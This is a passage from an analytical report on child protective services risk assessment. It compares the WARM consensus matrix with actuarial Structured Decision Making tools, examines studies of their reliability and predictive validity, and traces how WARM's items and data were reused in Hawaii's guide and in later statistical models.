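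Unlike caseworkers, the readers worked only from paper and never met the families. A file may contain little about a parent's nurturance or a child's attachment, both of which WARM included, but it will usually show the number of earlier reports. The researchers considered using specially written cases, which would have contained all the necessary facts but would have been tidier than real ones. They also doubted that meeting the family would have made raters more consistent, since subjective impressions tend to increase disagreement.

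### Eighteen months of new reports

A tool can be consistent and still identify the wrong families, so Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, tested prediction on a larger sample from the same four places. The sample initially included 1,400 families that CPS had investigated in the fall of 1995 or early 1996. Readers scored the files on all three tools wherever they could, and the researchers then looked for new investigations, new substantiated reports and placements over the next 18 months.

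The sample differed from an ordinary caseload. Readers took every substantiated case but only every fourth unsubstantiated one, and Michigan could supply files only for substantiated cases. The researchers then left out more than 180 families whose child was still in placement when the investigation closed, because parents have little chance to maltreat a child who lives elsewhere. They also left out Alameda County, where outcomes for 60 families were missing and the rates for the rest were suspiciously low. According to the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect, including Alameda would have made little difference to the overall pattern.

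About 900 families remained for each tool. These are the shares that CPS investigated again, and the shares with a new substantiated report:

| Risk level | Michigan: investigated | Michigan: substantiated | WARM: investigated | WARM: substantiated | California: investigated | California: substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 7% | 25% | 16% | 28% | 15% |
| Moderate | 32% | 15% | 35% | 16% | 38% | 18% |
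| High | 46% | 28% | 39% | 21% | 38% | 18% |

Families that Michigan's tool rated high risk were four times as likely to have a new substantiated report as families it rated low risk. WARM's low and moderate groups had the same rate of new substantiated reports, and its high group's rate was only five percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. California's tool did not distinguish moderate-risk from high-risk families on either outcome.

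If each tool had placed 100 families at each risk level, an agency using the Michigan tool and flagging only the high group would identify 28 of the 50 families with a new substantiated report. With WARM, it would identify 21 of 53, while choosing 100 of the 300 families at random would identify about 18. On the same assumption, the AUC for substantiated reports is about 0.67 for Michigan, 0.54 for WARM and 0.52 for California.

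WARM looks somewhat better on new investigations, where the rates rise from 25 to 35 to 39 percent across its risk levels and the AUC, on the same assumption, is about 0.57. OJJDP says the consensus-based tools' risk levels had little correlation with what happened to families. That is fair for substantiated reports, but it overstates WARM's failure to predict new investigations.

The Michigan tool had an advantage in the final comparison. After the researchers dropped Alameda, the sample included families from Michigan but none from California or Washington, so only the Michigan tool was tested partly in the state where it was developed. Its developers had built it from an earlier study of 2,000 Michigan families and checked it on another 1,000, so it was not simply being retested on the same cases. OJJDP also reports that it sorted families effectively in California, Florida and Missouri.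 Still, statistical tools usually work best in the places where their data were collected.

### Why families rated high had fewer new reports

English, Marshall, Brummel and Orme, researchers in Washington's own department, examined repeated reports to the state's CPS in a 1999 study. Families classified as high risk were less likely to have new reports than those classified as moderate risk, according to *Structured Decision Making® Risk Assessment* (2011), the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's evaluation of WARM's replacement. The institute, which does research for the legislature, treats the finding as evidence that WARM predicted poorly.

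That may be right, but such a reversal could also appear if investigators had rated the families correctly. If CPS removed more children from the high-risk homes, fewer of those parents had a child at home to maltreat. If it gave high-risk families more help, that help may have prevented further maltreatment. WARM's guide defined overall risk as the likelihood of abuse or neglect "absent successful intervention," so a high rating followed by effective treatment and no new report would not be a mistake.

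Data from Wisconsin counties show how large this effect could be. In a 1998 study that OJJDP summarizes, Wagner and Bell used an actuarial tool to sort families that CPS had investigated in 1995. They then compared 1,014 cases that the agency closed with 216 that it opened for services, by the share that had a new report within two years.

| Agency's decision | Low or moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
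|---|---|---|---|
| Case closed | 14.1% | 27.7% | 44.8% |
| Case opened for services | 14.6% | 15.2% | 23.6% |

Without services, the rate roughly doubled from the lowest risk group to the next. But if the counties had served every high-risk family and closed every low- or moderate-risk case, the rates would have been 15.2 percent for the high-risk families and 14.1 percent for the others. A tool that ranked families well would then have looked almost useless. If the services had been slightly more effective, the high-risk families would have had the lower rate.

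However, the counties did not choose at random which families to serve. They left many cases closed because the allegation was unsubstantiated, so the served and unserved families differed in other ways. OJJDP defends the comparison by arguing that the tool works for both substantiated and unsubstantiated cases. Even if it does, families who enter services may be more willing to change.

WARM's definition of risk offers another explanation. Although the guide mentioned likelihood, it defined the six levels by severity. Each level assumed that abuse or neglect would happen and, according to the guide, "only asserts how severe the child abuse/neglect will be when it occurs." English and Marshall describe investigators as considering both likelihood and seriousness, so investigators may not have followed the guide strictly. But one who did would rate a father who might shake a baby as high risk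 even if another incident was unlikely. A household with constant minor neglect might be rated moderate risk and be reported every few months. Counting new reports would then make the moderate group look more dangerous, even if every rating followed the guide.

Researchers could use different evidence to test each of these explanations. To test the effect of removals, they could count only the time that children spent at home. To test the effect of services, they could compare served and unserved families with the same WARM rating, ideally where places were scarce and assigned by chance. If the severity explanation is right, high-rated families would have fewer new reports but worse injuries. If investigators were simply poor judges, the reversal should persist when outsiders rate the same families and no agency acts on the ratings.

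Baird and Wagner's study comes close to two of these tests. It left out families whose child was still in placement, and its ratings came from outside readers whose scores had no effect on a family's treatment. Under those conditions, WARM's high group had slightly more new investigations than its moderate group. The agency's own actions therefore probably produced at least part of the reversal that English and colleagues found, although the two studies differed in families, states and raters.

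The services families received are only a partial defense of WARM, because they can't explain why it did so much worse than the Michigan tool. Readers applied both tools to nearly the same families, who had received the same help. A stronger defense is that WARM's levels stood for severity, so counting injuries to children would have been a fairer test. Baird's team had planned to do this but gave up because injuries were rare and agencies recorded them too inconsistently. The comparison therefore shows that WARM was poor at predicting whether CPS would substantiate another report, but leaves open whether it could identify the families where the next incident would be severe.

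### The developers' stake in the result

The Children's Research Center, which produced the result, had designed SDM, the larger system that includes Michigan's tool, and worked with states to install it. The Center therefore benefited from a result in SDM's favor. The choice of outcome also suited Michigan's tool, because its levels, unlike WARM's, represent the likelihood of further maltreatment.

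Some features of the study limit how far this interest could have affected it. The researchers tested all the tools on nearly the same families with the same follow-up, and the new reports came from agency records that the researchers did not create. They also gave their data to a public archive, where anyone can recalculate the results. The difference in kappa, 0.56 against 0.18, also seems too large for a modest bias in the design to explain.

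Evidence from elsewhere supports the criticism of consensus-based tools more strongly than the claim that the Michigan tool is better. English and colleagues worked for the department that had built WARM, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. In *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of a Consensus-Based, Child Welfare Risk Assessment*, Shlonsky, Black and Barber (2007) tested a 23-item tool that Ontario required province-wide. Three readers, who did not know the original scores, rated 132 case files. Agreement was better than chance on only eight of the 23 items. The researchers then followed 1,118 cases, most of them for at least 18 months, to see whether maltreatment recurred after the agency closed the case. The caseworkers' overall risk rating had no predictive value.

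Three of Ontario's items did show some reliability and predictive value: the child's behavior problems, the caregiver's substance abuse and the caregiver's own history of maltreatment. Their hazard ratios for recurrence ran from 1.16 to 1.22, where 1 means no relationship. These relationships are weak, but the overall judgment seems not to have reflected even them. WARM's matrix included all three subjects, so it too may have contained useful information that its summary rating didn't reflect. Shlonsky's findings concern a different tool, however. The research field was also small, and Shlonsky had taken part with Baird and Wagner in the meeting that led to Rycus and Hughes's review.

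The debate continued after Baird and Wagner concluded that actuarial tools were more accurate. Baumann, Law and colleagues scrutinized the actuarial tools in *Evaluating the effectiveness of actuarial risk assessment models* (2005). Johnson criticized their paper in a commentary, *The risk assessment wars*, and they replied. Johnson answered again in *Post-battle skirmish in the risk assessment wars* (2006). Both sides included researchers with earlier work in the field. Johnson had co-written a 1984 study on predicting repeated child abuse, an early step toward actuarial tools in CPS, and Graham, one of Baumann's co-authors, had published with English on caseworkers' risk assessments.

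Baird and Wagner found that a formula sorted old case files better than readers using a matrix did. Their design could not test what a caseworker adds after meeting the family, or whether workers given a score make better decisions than workers without one, so it could not settle whether actuarial tools help in practice. An agency would have to give the tool to some of its workers and withhold it from others, then follow the families of both groups.

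### Rycus and Hughes's criticisms applied to WARM

The 2003 review by Rycus and Hughes draws on this research, and Baird and Wagner were among its advisers, so it isn't independent confirmation. But its criticisms are specific enough to check against WARM.

One of the vague scales they criticize runs from "some gaps" to "significant gaps" to "gross deficits," and WARM used the last two phrases for parenting skills. One would expect such wording to produce low agreement like that among Baird's readers. But many other items in the matrix had clearer definitions, and the baseline rule could produce disagreement even with perfect definitions, so better wording alone would probably not have made the overall rating reliable.

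Rycus and Hughes also fault tools that treat physical abuse, neglect and sexual abuse as a single risk. WARM gave each family one overall risk level, whereas the Michigan tool scored neglect and abuse separately. After 11 studies, the Children's Research Center concluded that neglect and abuse were different enough to need separate scales. Separate scales could account for some of the Michigan tool's advantage. If so, the advantage does not come entirely from statistics, and a consensus-based tool could also have used separate scales.

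They also question whether there was an expert consensus. One comparison of risk assessment models found no factor that all of them shared, and about 40 percent of the factors appeared in only one model. The number of factors ranged from about six to about 50. If experts had agreed on what makes a family dangerous, their checklists should have overlapped far more. WARM was one of the longer models, with 37 items, but its length did not make it more accurate.

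They also report that many workers use risk forms only to record a decision they have already made. Washington's records are consistent with this, since in 1994–95 investigators gave thousands of families an overall risk level without completing the matrix. Where the decision came first, a low AUC reflects the accuracy of the investigator's intuition rather than that of the form.

Rycus and Hughes exaggerate, at least about WARM, when they compare many agencies' decisions to flipping a coin. WARM was close to chance at predicting substantiated reports, but it did provide some information about new investigations. It is more awkward for their side of the dispute that the better tool, Michigan's, was often wrong about individual families. Of the families it placed in its high-risk group, 72 percent had no new substantiated report within 18 months, and 54 percent had no new investigation.

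The guide to Baird's data, which the archive wrote with the Children's Research Center, addresses false positives by distinguishing classification from prediction. A high rating places a family in a group with a higher rate of new reports, but does not forecast that the family will have one. On this view, false positives are irrelevant. The distinction is statistically sound, and insurers set premiums the same way. But an agency that opens cases because of a high rating sends caseworkers to individual families, most of whom would not have had another substantiated report in that period. The error still affects those families, and how much it matters depends on whether the caseworker brings an offer of help or the threat of removal.

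## How far WARM spread and whether later algorithms descend from it

WARM did badly in tests, but Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) state in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* that over 30 states adopted it and that it "has been repurposed into more complex algorithmic systems." They cite no source for either statement. If both are right, WARM's weaknesses could still affect families across the country, even though Washington replaced it in 2007.

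### The number of states

In 1996, English counted at least 42 states that had adopted some form of CPS risk assessment since 1987. The count includes every kind of tool, and the tools had different purposes. If more than 30 states had adopted WARM, those states would have made up over 70 percent of English's count. The figure of 30 may have begun as a count of states with any risk tool, or any consensus-based one, that someone later attributed to WARM, the best-known example. That is only a guess, but it would explain why no list of states accompanies the number.

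WARM seems to have had some reach. The National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect calls its matrix one of the more widely used consensus-based systems, but does not say how many states used it. Baird's team also tested the matrix on families in four other states, but that does not mean those states had adopted it.

The best count of tools by state comes from 2011, when the foundation Casey Family Programs surveyed all 50 states and Puerto Rico. Brown and Packard (2012) summarize the answers in *Review of Child Welfare Risk Assessments*. Besides SDM, two approaches were common. In the ACTION model, workers look for threats to a child's safety and for the caregiver's capacity to protect the child. Signs of Safety puts more weight on working relationships with the family.

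| Tool | States using it | States using only this tool, in at least part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| SDM | 23 | 11 |
| ACTION model | 17 | 11 |
| Signs of Safety | 11 | 3 |
| Other or self-developed tools | 10 | – |

The first three totals overlap because eight states used both SDM and Signs of Safety and five used both SDM and the ACTION model. Three other states, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island, had no specific risk tool.

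WARM is not among the models in this count. A state that still used it, or its own version of it, would most likely be one of the ten in the last row, although some states combined a national model with their own tool. Iowa, for example, had modeled its tools on those of another state, which Brown and Packard do not name. WARM may have been more widely used in the 1990s, since other states could have dropped it by 2011, as Washington had. But the survey makes it very unlikely that 30 states still used it then.

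### Washington's wording in Hawaii

Later tools descend from WARM if their designers copied its items or trained a model on its ratings, but not if they came up with the same general idea independently. A count of the states that used WARM would not settle which of these happened.

The clearest copying appears in the *Comprehensive Strengths and Risk Assessment*, a June 2017 rating guide from Hawaii's Department of Human Services. Caseworkers rate 17 factors from 0 to 3, and many of the guide's definitions are nearly identical to those on Washington's reference sheet.

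| Factor and level | Washington | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, highest risk | "extremely hostile to agency contact or involvement with family" | "extremely hostile to CPS contact or involvement with the family" |
| Cooperation, moderate risk | "accepts intervention, but is non-cooperative" | "accepts intervention, but is non-cooperative" |
| Parenting skills, highest risk | "gross deficits in parenting knowledge and skills" | "gross deficits in parenting knowledge and skills" |
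| Substance abuse, moderate risk | "reduced effectiveness due to substance abuse or addiction" | "Reduced effectiveness due to substance abuse or addiction" |
| Economic resources, moderate risk | "family's resources inadequate to meet basic needs" | "can minimally meet basic needs, but crisis leaves family without means" |

Hawaii's nine factors on the caregiver's characteristics all closely match Washington's at most levels. Its factors on money, stress and social support share only a phrase or two with Washington's. Hawaii has no separate factor for the alleged abuser's access to the child or for sexual arousal by children, and it adds several examples at most levels.

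The structure also matches. Washington's sheet defined only four of its six levels, and Hawaii has four levels, with labels that combine Washington's. Level 1 is "Low/Moderately Low Risk" and level 3 is "Moderately High/High Risk." Hawaii also groups the factors on past and current abuse under the heading "Baseline Level of Risk," and in WARM the ratings for severity and frequency set the baseline for the overall level.

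Hawaii more likely took its wording from Washington, or from another state that had done so, than from an older source that both states used. Saxena and colleagues trace the cooperation item to the Family Risk Scales, which Magura, Moses and Jones published in 1987, but a common source for one item would not easily explain nine matching factors, the same level names and the same idea of a baseline.

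Some of Washington's items therefore outlived WARM by at least ten years. But Hawaii is only one state, and its guide, which includes the copied items, is another checklist for caseworkers making their own ratings, not an algorithm.

### A neural network trained on WARM ratings

Marshall and English (2000), in *Neural network modeling of risk assessment in child protective services*, used WARM data to train a neural network. They worked with the 2,011 Washington cases in which investigators had rated every item of the matrix. The network used the 37 ratings to predict the overall risk level that the investigator had given the family.

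To see why a neural network might help, imagine two families that both get a 5 for supervision. The child in one is 14, and the child in the other is six months old. A simple linear regression adds a fixed amount for each point on each item:

predicted risk = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₇x₃₇

Here the x's are the ratings and the b's are the weights. Poor supervision adds the same amount for a teenager as for a baby. A neural network instead passes several weighted sums of the ratings through S-shaped functions and combines the results. One of these functions can stay near zero when only the child's age or only the supervision is rated high risk, and rise sharply when both are. A researcher can add such combinations to a regression by hand, but 37 items make 666 possible pairs.

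The network classified cases better than linear or logistic regression. Marshall and English attribute this to its ability to capture such interactions, and they think it more closely approximates how people make decisions. WARM's baseline rule may explain part of the improvement, since no weighted sum can reproduce a rule that selects the highest of several ratings.

English and Marshall had also left out reports with more than one type of alleged abuse. Those reports tended to have higher risk tags, and investigators were more likely to keep the cases open. The network was therefore trained on cases that were simpler and probably less serious than a normal caseload.

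More importantly, it learned to imitate investigators, whose overall ratings had done little to predict new reports. The same two researchers had published a different network in 1999 that predicted new reports over a period of up to two and a half years. The factors that mattered most in the two networks were quite different:

- For the investigator's overall rating, they were the caretaker's parenting skills, recognition of the problem and stress, the child's emotional harm, and the frequency of abuse.
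- For new reports, they were the caretaker's own history of abuse, ability to protect the child and victimization of other children, hazards in the home, and the frequency of abuse. Three facts about the case also mattered: the type of abuse, whether CPS had substantiated it, and how long the case stayed open.

Only the frequency of abuse is on both lists. Even with the factors from the second list, a follow-up model explained only about 12 percent of the variation in new reports. An agency that automated the first network would have become more consistent, but it would also have reproduced the investigators' focus on the wrong factors.

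### Matrix ratings against case notes

The 2022 study by Saxena and colleagues used a later set of Washington data. *Factors that Influence the Decision Not to Substantiate a CPS Referral* (McCarthy and Clark, 2007) describes how English's team assembled it. The team began with 7,701 reports from September 1996 to August 1997 for which caseworkers had completed an optional investigation module. It drew 3,000 of these at random, and research analysts read 2,228 of them to obtain 2,000 cases. The analysts coded the caseworkers' written accounts numerically. For physical abuse, the codes ran from 1 for no marks to 6 for permanent disability or death.

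English's team had treated the matrix and the notes as separate sources. Saxena and colleagues compared them on 11 subjects that appeared in both and calculated two rates of mismatch. The "false negative" rate was the share of cases with a matrix rating of "no risk" among those where the notes described the risk. The "false positive" rate was the share of cases with a matrix rating of 3, 4 or 5 among those where the notes indicated no risk.

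| Subject | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.50% | 2.73% |
| Economic hardship | 27.22% | – |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25% | – |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.64% | 3.66% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.78% | 8.41% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.18% | 7.69% |
| Caregiver does not recognize the problem | 13.07% | 11.25% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.52% | – |
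| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.70% | – |
| Child unable to protect self | 2.30% | 45.35% |
| Social support | – | 5.23% |

In nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the matrix showed no risk from it. Some caseworkers may well have filled in the form carelessly. But a caseworker could also have noted exposed wiring on the first visit, then correctly rated the hazard at 0 when the investigation ended because the landlord had repaired it.

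The 45 percent for self-protection may have an even simpler explanation, the children's age. Hawaii's guide gives its highest risk rating on this factor to any child aged five or under, and half of the children in English and Marshall's 1994–95 sample were under five. If Washington's caseworkers reasoned the same way, they would have rated almost every baby as unable to protect itself without mentioning it in the notes. If the analysts then coded the lack of any mention as no risk, every such case would count as a mismatch.

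Saxena and colleagues caution that the percentages do not measure WARM's accuracy, because the same caseworker filled in the matrix and wrote the notes. In their example, a child has suffered sexual abuse but the main caregiver is now protecting the child, so the worker could rate the abuse as high risk in the matrix and still write that there is no continuing danger. The analysts who coded the notes could also have introduced some of the differences.

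The comparison has other weaknesses. The table has no case counts, and some of its percentages may rest on very few cases. For example, 9.52 percent could be 2 cases out of 21, and 3.70 percent could be 1 out of 27. The study's formula does not count a matrix rating of 1 or 2 as a false negative, however serious the risk in the notes, so the true disagreement could be larger. Saxena and colleagues also justify the line between 2 and 3 by saying that it determined how thorough an investigation a family received, which was true of the risk tag but not of the matrix.

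The table supports a narrower point, that the notes and the matrix each contain information the other lacks. A model trained only on the matrix would have no information about some of the dangerous homes that caseworkers had described in writing, or about why caseworkers thought a danger had passed.

### What the regression predicts

Saxena and colleagues then built the kind of model they were worried about, a logistic regression that classified the overall risk to the child. They used a stepwise procedure to select the most useful matrix items, trained the model on 80 percent of the cases, and tested it on the other 20 percent. It correctly classified 86.6 percent of the lower-risk cases and 80 percent of the higher-risk ones.

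These figures look far better than WARM's results in Baird's tests, but the regression predicts the caseworker's overall risk rating, not whether anyone later maltreated the child. The same worker supplied both the item ratings and the overall rating, so a fairly close match is unsurprising. At one point Saxena and colleagues describe the selected items as predicting "the likelihood of maltreatment," a claim their model cannot support.

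The item for the primary caregiver's cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio, 1.52. With the other items held constant, each extra point on its 0-to-5 scale multiplied the odds of a higher-risk rating by that amount, so going from 0 (a receptive parent) to 5 (an extremely hostile one) multiplied the odds by about 8. If a receptive parent had a 20 percent chance of a higher-risk rating, an extremely hostile parent with the same scores on the other items would have about a 67 percent chance.

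The exact ranking of the items is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for cooperation runs from about 1.29 to 1.80, and the one for nurturance from about 1.16 to 1.90, so either could be more important. Some other results seem implausible. A higher rating for the primary caregiver's sexual arousal by children lowered the odds of a higher-risk rating, with an odds ratio of 0.56, though caseworkers presumably did not see it as a sign of lower risk. The same item for a second caregiver raised the odds. Results like this can appear when items overlap heavily or when few families have a high rating on one of them. Cooperation is also missing from the list of factors that mattered most in Marshall and English's network, although that network had the same kind of target. Caseworkers probably did give weight to cooperation, but one regression can't establish that they gave it the most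 weight.

### Rating a parent's cooperation

Saxena and colleagues object that a cooperation rating does not show whether CPS's help would make the child safer, and that it depends partly on the caseworker. They cite research linking better engagement to caseworkers who listen, solve problems with the family and are reliable. A blunt or overworked investigator could provoke hostility that raises the family's risk rating, and the parent has no say in the rating.

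They also found that ratings for cooperation correlated at 0.5 or higher with several other items that depend on the worker's impression, including parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. This could mean that workers who disliked dealing with a parent marked that parent down on everything, or that parents who neglect their children are also more likely to resist CPS.

Asking the parents would be one way to separate the two. English's team interviewed 303 caregivers about their investigations, but in a different year, and McCarthy and Clark warn that the interviews cannot be combined with the 2,000 coded cases. The interviews may also have missed some of the angriest parents, since the team could not find 375 of the 978 eligible families.

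There is some evidence that a caretaker's cooperation affects the outcome of an investigation. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Decision-Making in Unsubstantiated Child Protective Services Cases* (2003), a federal synthesis that includes English's study, reports that investigators were more likely to substantiate a report when the caretaker was uncooperative or hostile to the agency. It also reports that an inconclusive finding was more likely when the caretaker was uncooperative. Both are plausible, since refusing to talk can look like guilt but can also keep the investigator from gathering evidence.

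The synthesis found no significant difference in substantiation by ethnic minority status or family income when other factors were held equal. That is somewhat reassuring, but those factors may include the disputed ratings. If some groups have more reason to distrust CPS and therefore get worse cooperation ratings, adjusting for cooperation could hide part of the disparity.

Cooperation matters because help that the family refuses will not protect the child. But overall risk in WARM meant the likelihood of maltreatment without successful intervention, so cooperation should affect the case plan more than the risk level. Combining the two in one rating makes it hard to tell whether a high rating reflects danger to the child or a bad relationship with the caseworker.

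Hawaii made a modest improvement. Its guide gives a 1 to a caregiver who "appears angry and uncooperative, but complies with service plan," so anger alone need not produce a high rating. It still gives a 3 to one who refuses to work with CPS, whatever the reason.

### Other origins of the later algorithms

Researchers turned WARM ratings into models in Marshall and English's network and the 2022 regression, but both were research projects. Saxena and colleagues do not identify an agency that uses a model trained on WARM's ratings. Washington kept those ratings in its own case management system, so they would have been of little direct use to an agency elsewhere scoring its own families. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for instance, uses local government records from Pennsylvania.

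According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using them, far fewer than the claim about 30 states might suggest.

Some of the work behind the later tools is older than WARM, including the 1984 study that Johnson co-wrote. In their 2020 review, Saxena and colleagues mention PLACECON, a 1986 computer system meant to help agencies decide where to place children. They also describe a federal program, launched in 1995, that paid for states to build electronic case records, which then supplied the data for actuarial tools. States would have had those records even without WARM.

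The review does support the broader concern behind the 2022 paper. Of the 50 publications it covered, 30 used standardized scales to rate the needs, strengths or risks of children and parents. One algorithm, for example, kept only the most statistically significant items from a longer assessment called CANS. Researchers have therefore often built models from other people's ratings, which can have the same problems as WARM's. This similarity in method doesn't establish that the models descend from WARM, which would require finding WARM's items or data in a later model.

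Assessing the child, the parent and their surroundings together is too common an approach to show that a tool descends from WARM. Kentucky told Casey in 2011 that its tool used an ecological model, as WARM did, but many researchers had adopted that theory of maltreatment. The available evidence supports the claims that at least one state copied WARM items into its paper guide and that academic studies reused WARM data, but not the claim that agencies repurposed WARM into their algorithms.

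The bias in cooperation ratings could still affect a model that has no cooperation item. Investigators may be more likely to substantiate reports about hostile parents, and the agency records those findings. A model that uses past findings to predict future ones may then score these parents higher, even if their children were in no more danger than others.

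## Structured Decision Making in Michigan and California

Structured Decision Making (SDM), the system whose risk tool did better than WARM in Baird and Wagner's tests, began in juvenile justice. In the late 1980s the Children's Research Center helped Alaska and Michigan build statistical tools to sort young offenders by how likely they were to offend again. In both states the same agency ran juvenile justice and CPS, and administrators asked whether a similar tool could identify the families most likely to maltreat a child again. According to OJJDP, Alaska's CPS became the first to use one, in 1988. Many people in child welfare thought the risk of maltreatment was too complex to reduce to a short list of factors. The developers replied that expert judgment goes wrong on complex problems, so a simple tool usually does better.

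The Casey survey counted 23 states using SDM in 2011. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015), a dissertation on how caseworkers use the tools, puts the number at over 30. Saxena and colleagues gave the same figure for WARM. They may have mistakenly attributed SDM's figure to WARM, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Building a score from old cases

To make an SDM risk assessment, researchers and agency staff first list factors that might matter, drawing on the literature, their experience and earlier studies. The researchers then read a large sample of old investigation files, perhaps 1,000, and record which factors each family had. They use only what the agency knew at the time, since a caseworker scoring a new family will not know what happens later. Next they look up what happened to each family afterward, including new reports, new substantiated reports, injuries and placements.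 They keep the set of factors that best divides families into three or four groups with different outcomes.

To see how researchers set the points, suppose that 15 percent of families with no earlier report had a new one within two years, compared with 25 percent of those with one earlier report and 35 percent of those with two or more. Each step adds ten percentage points, so the form could assign 0, 1 and 2 points. The researchers also have to allow for overlap between factors. Young parents are more likely to be the only adult at home, for example, so adding the full effect of each factor would partly count the same thing twice. Rounding the points to small whole numbers loses some precision, but it lets a worker add up the score by hand.

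The researchers then total the points for each family in the past cases and set the cutoffs between risk levels at scores where the rate of new reports climbs. The cutoffs also depend on the agency's resources. If it can serve only a fifth of the families it investigates, a high-risk group containing half of them will not help it choose which to serve.

The last step is to test the form on families whose records were not used to build it. If researchers test 60 useless factors by a standard that one in 20 passes by chance, about three will end up on the form. They will seem to work in the old files and then fail with new families. For this reason, Michigan's developers checked their tool on another 1,000 families, and OJJDP advises any state that borrows a form to test it locally within two years. California rechecks its form every five to seven years, and its caseworkers answer some supplemental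 questions so that researchers can see whether the answers are related to later harm. *New Hampshire Child Welfare SDM® Participatory Risk Validation Study* (2022), from Evident Change, the organization now behind SDM, describes a similar check in 2020 in which New Hampshire stakeholders took part.

### One family on California's form

OJJDP reproduces a California form from 1998, with 11 items on neglect and 12 on abuse. An investigator could have used it for the mother in the earlier example, who left her six-year-old son and baby daughter alone overnight. Suppose that she is 27, has no other adult at home, and has one earlier report, also for neglect. These are her points on the neglect scale:

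| Neglect item | This family | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current report is for neglect | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier reports | One | 1 | 2 |
| Children in the home | Two | 0 | 1 |
| Adults in the home | One | 1 | 1 |
| Age of primary caregiver | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Major problem with parenting skills, low self-esteem, apathy or hopelessness | None | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful relationships | None | 0 | 2 |
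| Current substance abuse | Alcohol only | 1 | 3 |
| Severe financial difficulty | No | 0 | 1 |
| Motivation to improve parenting | Motivated but unrealistic | 2 | 2 |
| Response to the investigation | Takes it seriously but missed appointments | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 9 | 20 |

On the abuse scale she gets a single point, for having two children. Nobody has alleged violence, harsh discipline or earlier abuse, so the other items are all zero. The investigator then looks up both totals:

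| Risk level | Neglect score | Abuse score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| Moderate | 5–7 | 3–5 |
| High | 8–12 | 6–9 |
| Intensive | 13–20 | 10–16 |

A family that scores high for neglect and low for abuse is rated high risk, because the higher of the two levels applies. California now calls the top level "very high."

Unlike WARM's matrix, this form always produces the same risk level when investigators agree on every item, but they can still disagree about the items. Four of the mother's nine points depend on how the investigator judges her attitude. She promised that it would not happen again but declined treatment, and this investigator considers her motivated but unrealistic. A colleague who believed the promise and accepted her reasons for missing the appointments would give her 0 on both of the last two items. Her total would then fall to 5, making the family moderate risk.

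The scoring of the motivation item also makes little sense as a judgment of the parent, since an unmotivated parent gets 1 point and a motivated but unrealistic one gets 2. But the developers chose points for how well they separated families in old files, and parents who overestimated themselves may have had more new reports than parents who admitted they did not care.

A parent's motivation and response to the investigation can together account for 5 of the 20 neglect points, and similar items for 3 of the 16 abuse points. The actuarial form therefore has the same problem as WARM's cooperation item, because a statistical link between a bad attitude and later substantiation may partly reflect how investigators react to the parent.

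### Overrides and recommended services

An investigator can depart from the score in two ways. A policy override, which some states call mandatory, moves a family to the top level whatever its points. The 1998 form lists five grounds:

- sexual abuse where the perpetrator is likely to have access to the child
- a non-accidental injury to a child under two
- a serious non-accidental injury that needs medical treatment
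- a child's death from abuse or neglect, now or in the past
- a positive drug or alcohol test of the mother or child

These grounds reflect how serious an incident was or how vulnerable a child is, not a statistical estimate of how likely another report is. The beating Eli Creekmore suffered on his third birthday would have put his family at the top level, however sorry his father seemed. WARM's baseline had a similar purpose, but a family's strengths could offset it. An override can also be blunt. The mother in the example, with only 9 points, would have moved to the top level if she had tested positive for alcohol.

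An investigator who thinks the form has missed something else can use a discretionary override, with a supervisor's approval. California's current rules allow this override only to raise the risk level, by one step, and require a written reason.

OJJDP says agencies typically opened cases for families at moderate or high risk and closed those at low risk. California now recommends closing a case at low or moderate risk if the child is safe. At high or very high risk, it recommends opening a case or referring the family to other services. If the child is unsafe, or safe only under a plan, it recommends opening a case at any risk level. If the children of the mother in the example are now safe, a score of 9 leads to an offer of help and a score of 5 to a closed case. The worker can decide otherwise but must explain why. The mother can also refuse help, and the case can end there if there are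 no grounds for a court petition, as it did under WARM's 90-day rule.

In open cases, the risk level determines how much caseworker time a family gets. Michigan's 1996 manual required one face-to-face contact a month at low risk, two at moderate, three at high and four at intensive, plus the same number of contacts with other people who knew the family. The developers considered this one of SDM's main benefits, because many agencies had given every family the same attention and so had too little time left for the most dangerous homes.

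### Intake and safety tools

CPS decides whether to investigate, how quickly to respond and whether the child can stay at home before an investigator completes the risk form. SDM has separate tools for these decisions. At intake, a worker checks whether the allegation meets the agency's criteria for an investigation and, if so, uses a decision tree to set the response time. In 2001 most places that used SDM accepted reports by their own rules and started using SDM when they set the response time.

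A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The first question in the physical abuse tree that OJJDP prints is whether the child has bruises or burns or needs medical care. Depending on the answers, later questions cover severe or bizarre discipline, whether the child is under seven or has a disability, whether the alleged abuser will have access to the child in the next 48 hours, whether the child is afraid to go home, and whether CPS has investigated abuse before. A day care worker's call about bruises on a three-year-old who lives with the alleged abuser leads to a visit within 24 hours. A report about a healthy 12-year-old, with a "no" to every question, can wait three to five working days. Neglect and sexual abuse have separate trees, and agencies set their own deadlines. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, used deadlines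 of one, 24 and 72 hours.

The tree replaces the kind of overall judgment that a Washington intake worker made in choosing a risk tag. But it is not actuarial, because experts and agency staff chose the questions and their order. A statistical version would be hard to build, because whether CPS may investigate is largely a legal question that researchers cannot answer from past outcomes. They also lack data on families whose reports CPS screens out, since nobody visits them and the agency learns little about them unless someone calls again.

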